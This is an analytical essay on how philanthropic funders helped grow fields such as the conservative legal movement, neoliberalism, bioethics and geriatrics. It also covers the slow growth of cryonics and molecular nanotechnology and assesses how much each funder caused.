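Teles starts his history with the liberals. Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s created great demand in government for liberal-leaning lawyers, many of whom later moved into law firms, universities and civil rights organisations. In 1963 the Supreme Court required states to provide lawyers for defendants who could not afford one. This expanded legal aid, which tends to attract left-leaning lawyers. Law students in the 1960s pressed for an education more relevant to social justice, which helped legal clinics expand greatly.

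The Ford Foundation had supported liberal legal organisations and law school programmes since the 1950s. It grew more ambitious after McGeorge Bundy became its president in 1966. According to a review of Teles's book in Philanthropy Daily, Ford gave seed money to at least 20 law firms that brought public interest cases. Ford's board worried that the grants were too political. Bundy appointed a committee of eminent lawyers, including four former presidents of the American Bar Association, to vet them, and all the grants went ahead.

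In the interview, Teles said that Ford had largely created this network, at first by itself. His book, as Muehlhauser summarises it, gives the government a larger part, since federal agencies and legal aid offices would have employed many liberal lawyers without Ford. Teles also thought that Ford had succeeded partly because conservatives did nothing similar for a long time. A later funder facing organised opponents may not be able to repeat Ford's results.

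### Henry Manne and the Olin Foundation

The first conservative success was law and economics, which uses economics to study legal rules, for example by asking how a bankruptcy rule affects what lenders do. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. One of its founders, Aaron Director, came to Chicago with money from the Volker Fund that the economist Friedrich Hayek had arranged. The field leans right as a whole, though many people in it lean left or have no political motive.

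The field also had plenty of easy and important work to do. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that he got tenure by applying to bankruptcy law the point that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. The ideas could therefore impress legal scholars on their merits, which must have made the funders' task much easier.

Teles credits much of the field's growth to Henry Manne, a legal scholar and persistent organiser and fundraiser. Manne ran seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and a similar programme for federal judges. He held conferences, taught law to economists and arranged fellowships that paid for economics students to take a law degree. He also founded the first law school centre for law and economics, in Miami. It moved to Emory University and then to George Mason University, where he built the law school's curriculum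 around the subject.

Some of Manne's projects failed, but others reached many people. Of the 33 students who held his fellowships, 16 became academics, mostly in law schools. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his seminars. Attendees included 67 judges on the federal courts of appeals and two future Supreme Court justices, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas.

These figures are a better measure of how many people Manne reached than of how much he influenced them. Some of the 16 fellows would probably have become academics anyway, since an economics student who also wants a law degree may already be planning a university career. Attending a seminar did not necessarily make a judge conservative, since Ginsburg attended one and became one of the Supreme Court's leading liberals. But the seminars did familiarize judges with economic arguments they had never studied, so lawyers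 could use those arguments in court with some hope of being understood.

The fellowships were named after the John M. Olin Foundation, which had learned about law and economics from Manne. The foundation at first funded his work passively, then developed its own strategy and took an active role. From the early 1980s it paid for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and Olin-funded programmes opened at eight more universities between 1986 and 1989. Over roughly the same years, Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to build the field. That is more than $9 million in 2017 prices, but less than a fifth of what HCAN raised for its campaign on health reform.

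Law and economics was already entering the academic mainstream in the 1980s, but few schools had made a permanent place for it. Olin's money probably spread the field to more universities, and sooner, than would have happened otherwise. Teles calls law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law of the previous 30 years, judged by how far its supporters had penetrated the law schools.

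James Piereson, who ran the Olin Foundation, preferred to give money to institutions rather than projects. At the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, he let the president decide how to distribute it. Teles argued in the interview that this kind of support lets an organisation change its tactics, because a good executive can move money faster than a funder can. The Field Foundation and Ed Scott had given similar freedom to the think tanks they funded.

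### The first law firms and the Horowitz report

Conservatives did much worse when they fought liberals in court. In the 1970s they set up their own public interest law firms, which specialised in regions of the country instead of legal issues, at a time when political power had moved to Washington. The firms also depended on local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles whenever government intervention favoured their own companies. And because the firms mostly reacted to liberal lawsuits, they could delay the other side but had little agenda of their own.

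In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report on these failures for the Scaife Foundation, and it circulated widely among conservative donors and activists. He made six main recommendations:

- Conservatives should show young lawyers that a caring and moral person could reject the left's views.
- They should organise by issue and function, not by region.
- Most of the movement should be near Washington.
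- It should depend less on business, whose money weakened both its consistency and its moral standing.
- It should compete with liberals in universities rather than in corporations.
- It should concentrate on the long intellectual contest, not on activities that were easy to count but had little effect, such as filing briefs in other people's cases.

The report and some others like it persuaded many foundations to withdraw money from the activities Horowitz had criticised. By the 1990s they were supporting groups that worked as he had recommended, including two new law firms, the Center for Individual Rights, founded in 1989, and the Institute for Justice, founded in 1991. The Institute's founders had refined their plans for more than a decade. The Institute represented ordinary people whose homes, businesses or choice of school were under threat from officials, which gave it the moral appeal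 Horowitz had wanted. Both firms took important cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them. According to Teles, none of the earlier firms had come close to this record, despite the millions donors had spent on them.

The Pacific Legal Foundation, one of the early firms, does not quite fit this account. Decker's *Political Investment, the Grassroots, and Policy Change* describes how lawyers from Reagan's administration in California set it up in 1973, with money from a construction magnate, to defend the state government against lawsuits from the left. Within a year, the firm was also suing government agencies on behalf of property owners. Its main target was the California Coastal Commission, which gave some owners of seaside land a building permit only if they let the public use part of the land. After a decade of lawsuits, the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that this practice was unconstitutional.

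The Pacific Legal Foundation had gone on the offensive about six years before Horowitz wrote his report, and it won an important precedent before the newer firms existed. This suggests that Horowitz's report deserves somewhat less credit for the change of direction, though it doesn't refute Teles, who was comparing overall records. Decker concludes that political investment proceeds in fits and starts and that people rarely carry out a long-term master plan.

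He also shows what such an investment can achieve without public support. The Reagan administration hired several lawyers from the Pacific Legal Foundation and similar groups, and they argued for stronger property rights from inside the government. But Pacific Legal never turned ordinary Californians against the Coastal Commission, and in the 1990s a Republican governor even signed a law that gave the commission more power. If voters never wanted a legal victory, they may let politicians limit its effects.

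### The Federalist Society

Conservative students who felt out of place in mostly liberal law schools started the Federalist Society in the early 1980s. Its founders remembered how an earlier group, Young Americans for Freedom, had split when libertarians walked out of its 1969 convention. They wanted to avoid such feuds and to attract centrists, so the Society held debates among people with different views and kept its distance from partisan campaigns.

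According to Teles, the Society recruited students and lawyers to the wider movement, gave them practice in defending their ideas at its debates, and made conservative arguments more respectable in the legal profession. Most important, it introduced people to one another, and Republican officials could later use these connections to find like-minded judges and staff.

These connections were largely by-products of the debates, which most people attended because they found them interesting. Teles thinks the events worked because nobody had designed them mainly for networking. The debates also changed what conservatives believed. Conservatives had once argued that judges should defer to legislators. Later they held that judges should follow the intentions of those who wrote the Constitution, and eventually the meaning its words had when it was adopted.

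The Federalist Society is good evidence that a funder can strengthen its side without a particular law or ruling in mind. It also shows how little control the funder has. Teles said in the interview that the Society's original funder had not planned its enormous consequences, and that results in politics are not proportional to the pressure applied. He also said that foundations generally do better when they back something already under way. Manne and the students fit that description, since each had an idea and the energy to pursue it before the foundations became heavily involved.

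### Hayek's long-term plan

Muehlhauser's second case, the neoliberal intellectual movement, covers a longer period. Neoliberals revived and updated nineteenth-century ideas about free markets, and they typically favour free trade, privatisation and limited government. Muehlhauser became aware of the case through discussions of a 2016 essay by Kerry Vaughan on what effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, could learn from the movement.

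Histories of neoliberalism usually begin in 1938, when 26 thinkers met to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. They wanted an alternative to both socialism and the old doctrine that governments should leave markets alone, and one of them, Alexander Rüstow, called it "neoliberalism". The Second World War interrupted their work. In 1944 Friedrich Hayek published *The Road to Serfdom*, a moral case for economic freedom, and an abridged version in *Reader's Digest* reached a much wider audience the next year. In 1947 he created the Mont Pèlerin Society, where scholars who shared these views could meet and develop them.

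Hayek's plan for spreading the ideas was to win over academics first, along with the journalists and think tank analysts who pass academics' ideas on to the public. He wanted supporters to put this long-term work ahead of immediate political aims and be willing to imagine policies that no government would yet adopt. He persuaded many thinkers and donors to follow the plan, although the mid-1940s through the 1960s were perhaps the worst time for his views, as most Western governments then accepted a large role for the state in managing the economy.

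In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high, and the international system of fixed exchange rates collapsed. Many people took this as a failure of Keynesian economics, which was then dominant. Neoliberals had an alternative ready and supporters in universities and government. A group of economists known as the Chicago Boys remade Chile's economy, Paul Volcker became head of the US central bank, and Thatcher and Reagan won office. Hayek and his ally Milton Friedman won Nobel prizes. After the 2008 financial crisis, which many people blamed on neoliberalism, no rival was in a position to replace it the way it had replaced Keynesian economics.

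This roughly fits Karnofsky's argument, but the funders did not cause the crises of the 1970s, and Thatcher was elected 32 years after the Mont Pèlerin Society was founded. Muehlhauser thought the usual story was roughly accurate but that it played down luck and might exaggerate how dominant the ideas became. The Chilean example is a poor guide for most funders, because the economists there worked under a military dictatorship and didn't have to persuade voters.

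Schambra (2006), a conservative insider, raised a different difficulty in a speech, *How Effective is Conservative Philanthropy?* He argued that American liberalism got into trouble in the 1960s through its own mistakes, above all in Lyndon Johnson's antipoverty programmes. Hardly any of the famous conservative think tanks and foundations existed then. Donors such as Olin, Scaife and Bradley began funding them in the 1970s and 1980s, when liberalism was already in decline.

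If he is right, funders built much of the American conservative network quickly, after they saw an opportunity. Hayek's circle had developed its economic ideas much earlier, so those were available, but the organisations that brought conservative ideas into American politics were mostly newer. The history therefore supports early work on ideas more than building a complete set of organisations decades in advance.

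### Ideas that suited rich backers

Muehlhauser's main objection to the usual account of neoliberalism's success is that it leaves out big business. He suggested that the largest reason for that success may be that neoliberal policies benefit companies and wealthy people, who are unusually able to promote ideas they like. They promoted neoliberal ideas aggressively from the 1970s on, directly and through their foundations. A movement whose ideas do not enrich powerful people might fail with the same strategy.

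Schambra, who is on the other side of the political argument, partly agrees. He said that rich businessmen would have paid for economic defences of the free market anyway, and that religious leaders would still have defended traditional values. In his view, the foundations' unique contribution was paying for scholarship on the American Founding, including the *Federalist Papers* and the writings of Alexis de Tocqueville. Free-market economics had rested on European theories, and its supporters often quarrelled with religious conservatives. The study of the Constitution gave both groups a common language and made their views seem more American.

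Schambra had worked at the Bradley Foundation, which funded some of this scholarship, so he was partly praising his own colleagues. It is also very hard to tell whether studies of Tocqueville held a political coalition together. But he was right to assess counterfactual impact by looking for work that nobody else would have paid for.

The legal movement complicates the objection. Business money had weakened the first law firms, because companies wanted favourable rulings for themselves rather than a consistent defence of free markets. Horowitz thought conservatives would do better with less business money. But the foundations that replaced companies as funders had large fortunes, often from industry, so the movement could be independent of particular companies without being independent of the interests of the rich.

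Ford's work on the liberal side is a better counterexample. Ford, a very large funder, paid for law firms and university programmes, much as Olin later did, but the lawyers it supported mostly worked for minorities, poor people and the environment. The method can evidently work for ideas that don't make donors richer. But Ford also had powerful help, because the government's growing demand for liberal lawyers helped in some of the ways that business helped neoliberalism.

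American environmentalism grew even though it often obstructs business. Foundations gave early money to nearly all the new environmental groups of the 1960s and early 1970s, but the largest groups came to rely mainly on individuals and small donors. Some of the movement's gains were also lucky. Its major organisations had almost no part in the 1969 law that required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects, but that law later gave them one of their best grounds for suing the government. Environmentalism shows that a movement can win without rich beneficiaries, but it had mass support, which Hayek's plan did not rely on.

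A funder whose cause has neither a powerful beneficiary nor a mass following can therefore expect slower results than Hayek's supporters got after 1970. The funder can make up for some of the missing money by funding the work for longer, but it cannot easily replace the political pressure that an industry or millions of members can apply.

### What other funders could copy

Teles warned that the most serious mistake would be to make "carbon copies" of conservative organisations. The Federalist Society suited conservative students isolated in liberal law schools, and people in a different position need something else. In the interview he added that political tactics work only until opponents learn to counter them, which is another reason to fund organisations that can adapt.

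Conservative funders had themselves imitated liberals. Schambra describes how the writer Irving Kristol urged donors to reproduce the think tanks, journals and university centres that had supported liberals for decades. This is more compatible with Teles's account than it seems. The general idea of supporting scholars and institutions served conservatives well, but a specific form they borrowed, the public interest law firm, worked poorly until they adapted it to their needs.

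Teles thought the lessons from the funders' behaviour were more widely useful. The funders were willing to hear brutal criticism of groups they had funded. They also practised what he calls "spread betting", backing many people and expecting a few to do very well. Open Philanthropy later cited this approach in defence of hits-based giving. The heads of the Scaife, Bradley and Olin foundations stayed in their posts for decades. Instead of numerical targets, they relied on their own judgement of people, informed by contacts who trusted them.

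A funder who relies on friends' opinions in this way may keep supporting those friends after they have stopped being useful, and the three foundations' judgement looks better now because some of their grants were so successful. The Horowitz report was a safeguard because it harshly reviewed the whole movement for donors without reducing the work to a few measures, so Teles's account is an argument against narrow measurement but not against evaluation.

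Schambra went further and thought that conservative donors succeeded partly because they did not care much about success. In his account, they believed they were right, expected to lose and kept giving anyway. Such conviction may explain their patience, but Open Philanthropy could not adopt it and still choose causes by how much good its money is likely to do. At some point it has to decide whether a field that shows no results needs more time or was a mistake to fund.

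### How closely Open Philanthropy checked the story

Muehlhauser wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. He found Teles's book perhaps the most impressive of the more than 50 histories he read or skimmed for the project, and the other sources he consulted seemed to agree with its basic account. He therefore adopted the book's account and lessons as a reasonable best guess for an outsider. This was sensible given his time limit, but the commissioned studies took much more work.

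Teles had also supplied much of the argument that his history was now being used to support. Four years after Karnofsky's posts, Muehlhauser studied one of the best examples and again relied mainly on Teles. The book may well be right, but it gave Open Philanthropy a fuller account of Teles's view rather than an independent assessment.

Muehlhauser consulted histories of neoliberalism by both admirers and critics, but mostly skimmed them. He took no position on whether the movement's rise had been good for the world. He warned that his impressions of neoliberalism and the conservative legal movement were more likely to be mistaken than his impressions of bioethics, the only field he had investigated fairly thoroughly.

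## Bioethics and geriatrics

Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. In the 1960s the field was little more than a series of conferences. By the mid-1980s its scholars had advised government commissions, influenced court decisions and written the textbooks that medical students used. He looked more briefly at geriatrics, the medicine of old age, where one foundation spent hundreds of millions of dollars over 30 years. In both fields the funders mostly used obvious methods, such as paying for centres, fellowships and courses, and he concluded that these methods often work.

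### How American doctors lost control of medical ethics

Until the 1960s, Americans generally left medical ethics to doctors, who took it to mean competently doing what was best for the patient. New technology then raised questions that medical knowledge could not answer. In Seattle, Belding Scribner developed a permanent tube that let kidney patients use a dialysis machine repeatedly, but his hospital had only 17 places for outpatients. He appointed a committee of a surgeon and several laypeople, including a minister, a banker and a housewife, to choose the patients. According to *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio 2016), the committee considered factors such as income, marital status and education, and Scribner caused an uproar when he described its work at a media convention. In 1972 the *New York Times* revealed a worse scandal at Tuskegee, where government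 researchers had deceived African American men with syphilis and left them untreated for decades.

Muehlhauser took his explanation of why bioethics began in America largely from *Before Bioethics* (2013) by Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics. Baker pointed out that Europe had the same disruptive inventions, so they cannot explain why the field began in America. He thought the conduct of the American Medical Association (AMA) explained the difference. From 1903 until the 1970s, the AMA published ethical principles but left each doctor to interpret them. It was also busy opposing public health insurance and the racial integration of medicine. When legislators, officials and judges wanted guidance on experiments or dying patients, organised medicine had no authoritative position to offer, so they looked elsewhere.

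By the 1970s, a small number of scholars, many of them theologians or philosophers, were working on bioethics full-time, often with money from foundations or the government. They had done enough work for officials to accept them as the experts. American medical schools had hardly taught the subject, so doctors had written no established textbooks to compete with theirs.

Many doctors were annoyed because they thought nobody could judge such cases without medical training. The early bioethicists also tended to be more religious than doctors, more attached to fixed moral rules, and more cautious about new treatments.

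Baker's comparison with Europe is the best part of his argument. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities. Britain's National Health Service quietly reserved dialysis for younger patients, so it never had a public argument like the one in Seattle. But the United States also had unusually rich private foundations and courts willing to rule on medical decisions. Either could explain part of the difference, so the comparison does not show that the AMA's neglect was the main cause.

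### The Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute

Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center, the first major institute for bioethics, in 1969. Its early money came mainly from the Rockefeller Foundation, the federal National Endowment for the Humanities, and two individual donors, John D. Rockefeller III and Elizabeth Dollard. The center hired researchers, ran workshops, brought in visiting scholars and started the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal. Callahan recalled that the founders had expected a staff of four or five at most.

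The Kennedy Foundation paid for the second institute, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. They built a research library, organised lectures and classes, made television programmes and edited an encyclopedia of bioethics.

The institute probably had its largest effect through two texts. Tom Beauchamp, one of its early hires, was the main author of the Belmont Report, a federal commission's statement of principles for research on human subjects. He and James Childress also wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook that teaches students to weigh respect for patients' choices, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

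Other grants spread bioethics more widely. The Kennedy Foundation paid for programmes at Harvard's School of Public Health in 1972 and the University of Wisconsin's medical school in 1973. The Russell Sage Foundation gave substantial early support to the Society for Health and Human Values, which had less influence than the two institutes.

Muehlhauser estimated that the early funders spent $10–20 million on this work from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He did not divide the total between foundations and government, so the foundations' share may have been much smaller. He also couldn't tell from his reading whether the foundations had been active or passive funders, but he noted that many of the people involved were still alive in 2017 and that someone could ask them.

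### How much changed in schools and hospitals

Baker's figures, which Muehlhauser quotes, exaggerate how quickly medical ethics courses and hospital ethics committees spread, because the later surveys counted different things from the earlier ones. According to Baker, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey in 1972 required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984, 84% did. Only 4.3% of hospitals had an ethics committee to advise on difficult cases in 1983, and two years later 60% had one.

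*Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) describes the 84% figure for medical schools as the share of responding schools that taught "human values" in the first two years, and dates it to 1985. This is a looser standard than a required ethics course, since a school could presumably meet it with a few lectures in another course. The encyclopedia article *Bioethics Education* describes the figure similarly and gives results from several other surveys. The table adds the 1982 result from *Teaching Ethics in the Health Care Setting Part I*.

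| Year | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Required course in medical ethics | 0 of 94 schools |
| 1974 | Any required teaching of medical ethics | 6 of 107 schools |
| 1982 | Medical ethics as a required course | 38 of 127 schools |
| 1985 | Some teaching of "human values" in the first two years | 84% of responding schools |
| 1989 | Separate required course in medical ethics | 43 of 127 schools |
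| 2000 | Separate required course in medical ethics | 46 of 125 schools |

The share of schools with a required ethics course therefore rose from zero to about a third in 17 years, and 100 schools were also covering ethics within other required courses by 1989. This growth was slower than Baker's figures suggest, but still large. Most of it had happened by 1982, when the institutes had been running for about a decade. The body that accredits medical schools began to require some teaching on ethical subjects only in 1985, so that rule cannot have caused the earlier growth.

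The hospital figures are less reliable. The 4.3% comes from a survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds. Heitman (1995), in *Institutional Ethics Committees*, reports that a 1982 survey for a presidential commission on medical ethics found committees in 3% of 602 hospitals, and that every hospital with a committee had over 200 beds. Both percentages come to about 18 hospitals, so they probably describe the same committees.

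The 60% comes from a separate series of surveys by a society of patient representatives at the American Hospital Association, which had found committees in 26% of responding hospitals in 1983. In that series, the share of hospitals with a committee roughly doubled in two years, whereas Baker's figures imply a fourteenfold rise. Even the doubling is doubtful, because the number of non-teaching hospitals with a committee fell by almost 10% between the two surveys. Hospitals had little reason to abolish committees they had just set up, so a different group of hospitals may have answered the second time.

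Nearly all American hospitals eventually set up an ethics committee or similar body. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* puts the share of general hospitals with an ethics programme at 97.1%. But many consultation services were rarely used. In a survey of more than 500 general hospitals in 1999 and 2000, the median ethics consultation service had handled three cases in the previous year.

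### How much the funders caused

The foundations contributed little to the spread of ethics committees. Heitman traces the idea to the Catholic Hospital Association of Canada, which recommended such committees in 1971, and to a 1975 article by an American physician, Karen Teel. The New Jersey Supreme Court cited Teel in 1976, when it let the father of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state, have her respirator withdrawn. The judges suggested consulting an ethics committee in such cases, mistakenly believing that hospitals commonly had one.

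In 1983 the federal government issued the "Baby Doe" rules, which treated withholding care from severely impaired newborns as discrimination. Doctors and hospitals wanted to keep federal investigators out, so they promoted local committees as an alternative. The AMA, which had opposed the idea, called for voluntary committees in 1984. From 1992, hospitals needed a committee or something similar to keep their accreditation.

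A legal requirement could make committees much more common. Maryland made them compulsory in 1987, and two years later 55 of the 63 hospitals in a survey there had one, compared with only 29 of 114 in neighbouring Virginia. In the District of Columbia, 14 of 18 hospitals had one without such a law, so committees could also be common without a requirement. Virginia's result also makes it harder to believe that 60% of hospitals nationwide had committees in 1985.

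The institutes contributed some of the thinking, and the Hastings Center held a conference on the committees' role in 1977. The institutes' influence is clearer in what people learned. Beauchamp and Childress's book was available when medical schools and hospital committees needed reading material, and Baker says a generation learned from it to discuss cases in terms of its four principles.

Several historians in Muehlhauser's bibliography emphasize causes other than funding. David Rothman's *Strangers at the Bedside* attributes the demand for outside supervision of doctors to new technology and research scandals. Tina Stevens sees bioethics as part of the wider criticism of science in the 1960s. Aulisio attributes the committees to new technology, urgent decisions and disagreement about values in society, and gives funders no role. These accounts are compatible with Muehlhauser's, but they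 imply that funders made less difference, because Americans would have wanted people other than doctors to help make these decisions even without the Hastings Center.

Muehlhauser thought the field would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, though he found it hard to be sure. He also thought they "got lucky" in how revolutionary the effects were. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey went further in their history *Observing Bioethics*, considering it highly likely that bioethics would have been "stillborn" without money from foundations and federal agencies, but they were judging private and public money together. If only the foundation money had been missing, the National Endowment for the Humanities might have paid for more. A few universities were also hiring philosophers and theologians to teach medical students by the early 1970s.

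Slower growth could still have made a lasting difference. The Hastings Center opened seven years before the Quinlan ruling. If the scholars had started several years later, the first commissions and courts would have had to rely more on doctors, lawyers and clergy. The early laws and rulings still shape American medicine. The funders could not have known when those cases would come, but as with Carnegie's nuclear grants, the people they supported had prepared shortly before their work was needed.

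### Whether bioethics made medicine better

Muehlhauser did not judge whether the change was good. The case for it starts with Tuskegee, where doctors' control of their own ethics had failed the men in the study. Britain also left the rationing of dialysis to doctors, and older patients lost access to a life-saving treatment with almost no public discussion.

The main counterargument is that ethical review can also cause deaths by delaying good treatments. Nobody can identify the patients who would have lived, unlike the victims of a scandal, so a field that began by reacting to scandals may give these deaths too little weight. Muehlhauser's reading list also includes *Thieves of Virtue* by Tom Koch, a critic of bioethics or at least of the way it developed.

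Some critics object to the topics bioethicists chose to work on. According to *Bioethics Education*, courses have concentrated on birth, death and exotic technology and neglected doctors' everyday work and the fair distribution of care. There is also little evidence that the teaching improved doctors' behaviour. Lakhan and colleagues report that some studies found it improved moral reasoning, while others found it made doctors less sensitive to ethical concerns. In one survey, 62% of students near the end of medical school felt that their ethical principles had seriously eroded or disappeared.

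In Soskis's terms, the grants were a mechanistic success, because they built a field that changed what hospitals and medical schools do, but nobody has established how much humanitarian good they did. For a funder like Open Philanthropy, $10–20 million is therefore a rough price for influence over medical ethics, though the benefit to patients could have been worth far more or far less than that.

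### The Hartford Foundation's 30 years in geriatrics

Geriatrics was more developed than bioethics when its main private funder, the John A. Hartford Foundation, began funding it. By the early 1980s it had its own journals, textbooks and professional societies, but it was small compared with the baby boom generation that would eventually need it. The foundation's trustees considered dozens of subjects and decided that the health care system was badly unprepared for an older population. They withdrew from other areas and concentrated almost entirely on geriatrics.

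Between 1982 and 2012 the foundation made 560 grants worth $451 million, according to the John A. Hartford Foundation's *Celebrating Thirty Years of Aging and Health* (2012). That is an average of about $800,000 each. By the early 1990s the work had settled into two parts, which were training people at universities and finding better ways to care for older patients. The foundation paid for:

- centres of geriatric medicine at medical schools
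- support for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and junior faculty
- training for practitioners and for the people who would teach them
- research, new curricula and awards
- direct improvements to services, increasingly through teams that coordinated a patient's care.

About ten years in, the foundation began to expand its funding beyond geriatricians. It paid to teach surgeons and other specialists, and later nurses and social workers, how to care for older patients. This made sense because most old people rarely or never see a geriatrician. The foundation also worked with its grantees to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams. These questions cost little, but they give every medical school a reason to teach the subject, including those that never received a grant.

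The John A. Hartford Foundation reported that by 2012 over 90% of undergraduate nursing programmes had added material on ageing, and all 200 accredited schools of social work had specialised content on older people. Like the 84% figure for medical ethics, these figures do not measure how much the students learned. Doctors could also gain board certification in geriatric medicine by then, though the medical profession's own boards had to agree to that.

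Muehlhauser found that many of the grants had worked quite well and some had been disappointing, but he did not say which. He had little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the foundation, which he thought was perhaps second in importance only to the Veterans Administration, the federal agency that runs hospitals for former soldiers. His view is plausible given the size and length of the programme.

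However, the evidence comes largely from the foundation's side. Muehlhauser's main source was an interview with Norman Volk, the former chair of the foundation's board, which he recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Norman Volk, April 1, 2016* (2016). He also used the foundation's anniversary report, which quotes several admirers, at least one of whom had led a programme it funded. A foundation is more likely to celebrate its good grants than to explain its bad ones, though this is no reason to think the programme failed. Muehlhauser found it hard to judge how efficiently the foundation had spent its money.

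One disappointment is that the United States still had a shortage of geriatricians after 30 years of grants. In March 2012 the American Federation for Aging Research (2012) announced nearly $2.5 million of Hartford money for 83 fellows and junior faculty at 28 centres, and said the awards addressed a "critical need for geriatricians". The federation ran the awards and had an interest in stressing the need. The oldest baby boomers had only just turned 65, so most of the demand was still to come. For the United States to have enough geriatricians now, the supply would have needed to grow much faster after 2012 than it had before.

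Without the grants, there might have been even fewer geriatricians, but the shortage does suggest a limit to what training grants can do. A fellowship pays for a year or two, but a young doctor choosing a specialty also considers her pay for the rest of her career, which depends mostly on the government and other insurers. The later work with nurses, surgeons and social workers may have been the better use of money because it did not depend on persuading anyone to become a geriatrician.

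### How far the obvious methods worked

*New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) lists the obvious methods for growing a young academic field: workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and requests for proposals, in which a funder announces a subject and invites researchers to apply. For advocacy, it lists student clubs, local gatherings and popular media. Muehlhauser claims that funders have tried most of these methods and that they often work. Open Philanthropy later used several of them in its AI grantmaking.

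Bioethics and geriatrics both support a modest version of the claim. Their funders used many of the methods on the academic list, and both fields grew. Neither needed an especially clever plan, which fits Karnofsky's earlier impression that philanthropy's successes rarely depended on one. A funder new to a field can reasonably start with these methods instead of looking for something original.

The same methods had very different results for the money in the two fields. The Hartford Foundation alone spent more than 20 times as much on geriatrics as Muehlhauser's upper estimate for bioethics. Prices roughly quadrupled between the mid-1970s and 2012, so the real gap was smaller, but still several-fold. Even so, bioethics transformed its subject, while geriatrics was still short of doctors.

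Much of the difference probably comes from what each field needed. A few dozen scholars could write the reports and textbooks of bioethics, and every hospital and medical school could then use them at almost no extra cost. Geriatrics needed thousands of people who could treat patients, and somebody had to train each of them. Bioethics also took up a subject that doctors had neglected, just as the public began to care about it. A funder choosing between two young fields might learn more by asking whether each one resembles bioethics or geriatrics in these respects than by comparing lists of methods.

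Both histories also point to the value of outside requirements, which the list omits. Rules from outside the field did much to spread ethics committees, and the Hartford Foundation sought a similar effect through licensing exams. Centres and fellowships produce people and ideas, but institutions with no interest in the subject may ignore them until a regulator, an accreditor or an examiner gives them a reason not to. The earlier grants still matter, because a rule that requires teaching achieves little without teachers or textbooks.

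The two cases cannot show which of the obvious methods were effective, because the funders used so many at once. The Hartford programme might have allowed a better test. A researcher could compare medical schools that received one of its centres with similar schools that applied and narrowly missed, and count how many graduates of each went on to work with older patients. No such comparison is possible for bioethics, because its two main institutes served the whole country.

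## Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Two of the fields in the early field growth report hardly grew. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that doctors in the distant future will revive and cure them. Cryonics companies began freezing people in the 1960s but had preserved only about 250 by 2015. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology in which tiny machines called assemblers would bond atoms so precisely that they could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Its supporters have promoted it since the mid-1980s without attracting much money or scientific attention. Both fields survived largely on gifts from philanthropists.

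Muehlhauser suspected that the advocates had made things harder for themselves. In both fields they wrote for the general public before doing much technical work. This irritated the nearest established scientists, who were chemists for nanotechnology and cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things, for cryonics. These scientists thought their own research deserved the attention more, and some wrongly suspected that the publicity was bringing in a lot of money. The advocates then made matters worse by writing dismissively about the scientists, who were their most natural source of recruits and research funding. Perhaps largely as a result, the scientists turned to boundary work, the sociologists' term for an established science's efforts to keep out a rival or newcomer.

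Muehlhauser was very unsure about this. He conceded that doubts about whether either technology could work might explain the slow growth entirely.

### How cryobiologists turned against cryonics

Much of the detail about cryonics comes from Mike Darwin, a prominent cryonicist who took part in many of the events. In *Cold War*, Darwin (1991) described himself as one of the "generals" and warned readers about his prejudices.

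In his history, some cryobiologists were friendly to cryonics at first. Robert Ettinger's book *The Prospect of Immortality* brought the idea to the public in 1964, and several cryobiologists were interested, partly because they hoped for research money. In July 1968 Arthur Rowe, later one of the sternest critics of cryonics, gave practical advice by phone to a New York group that was about to freeze its first patient. Armand Karow accepted a grant from the same group and wrote a column for its newsletter. Five cryobiologists were still on a cryonics advisory council in March 1969, but within about a year colleagues had pressed all of them to resign.

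Relations were much worse by the early 1980s. In September 1981 Harold Meryman, the president of the Society for Cryobiology, circulated a draft policy stating that selling people the hope of revival bordered "more on fraud than either faith or science". Cryonics, the movement's magazine, reported that several members of the society's board thought a ban on cryonicists was indefensible or unnecessary. According to Cryonics (1982), the board argued about it for several hours at a later meeting. That July, Meryman tried to adopt new bylaws at a business meeting that lacked a quorum. Jerry Leaf, a cryonicist and society member, objected, and the society decided to put them to a vote of all its members. The vote "went heavily against us", Cryonics (1983) reported. Darwin accepted that most cryobiologists wanted the change and that their leaders had not imposed it.

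Under the new rule, as it appears in the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995), the board could refuse, suspend or expel anyone whose conduct it thought detrimental to the society, if two-thirds of the governors agreed. The rule gave freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them as an example of such conduct. A member facing expulsion was entitled to 14 days' notice and could petition the board. The society removed the rule in December 2017. Its 2018 position statement treats what happens to a person's body as a personal choice, but calls cryonics an act of "speculation or hope, not science".

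The best evidence of boundary work is from 1985, when the society's board refused to publish two abstracts by cryonicists. The research was on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, not on cryonics, and the cryonicists had presented it at the society's annual meeting. The society's president and treasurer defended the work, and the cryonicists agreed not to mention their institution or funders. The board still voted ten to none against publication, with one abstention. In the minutes, which Darwin quotes, the board gave harm to the society as its reason and did not mention the quality of the work. Four years later James Southard, the society's vice-president, said on television that reviewers had not considered the work bona fide science.

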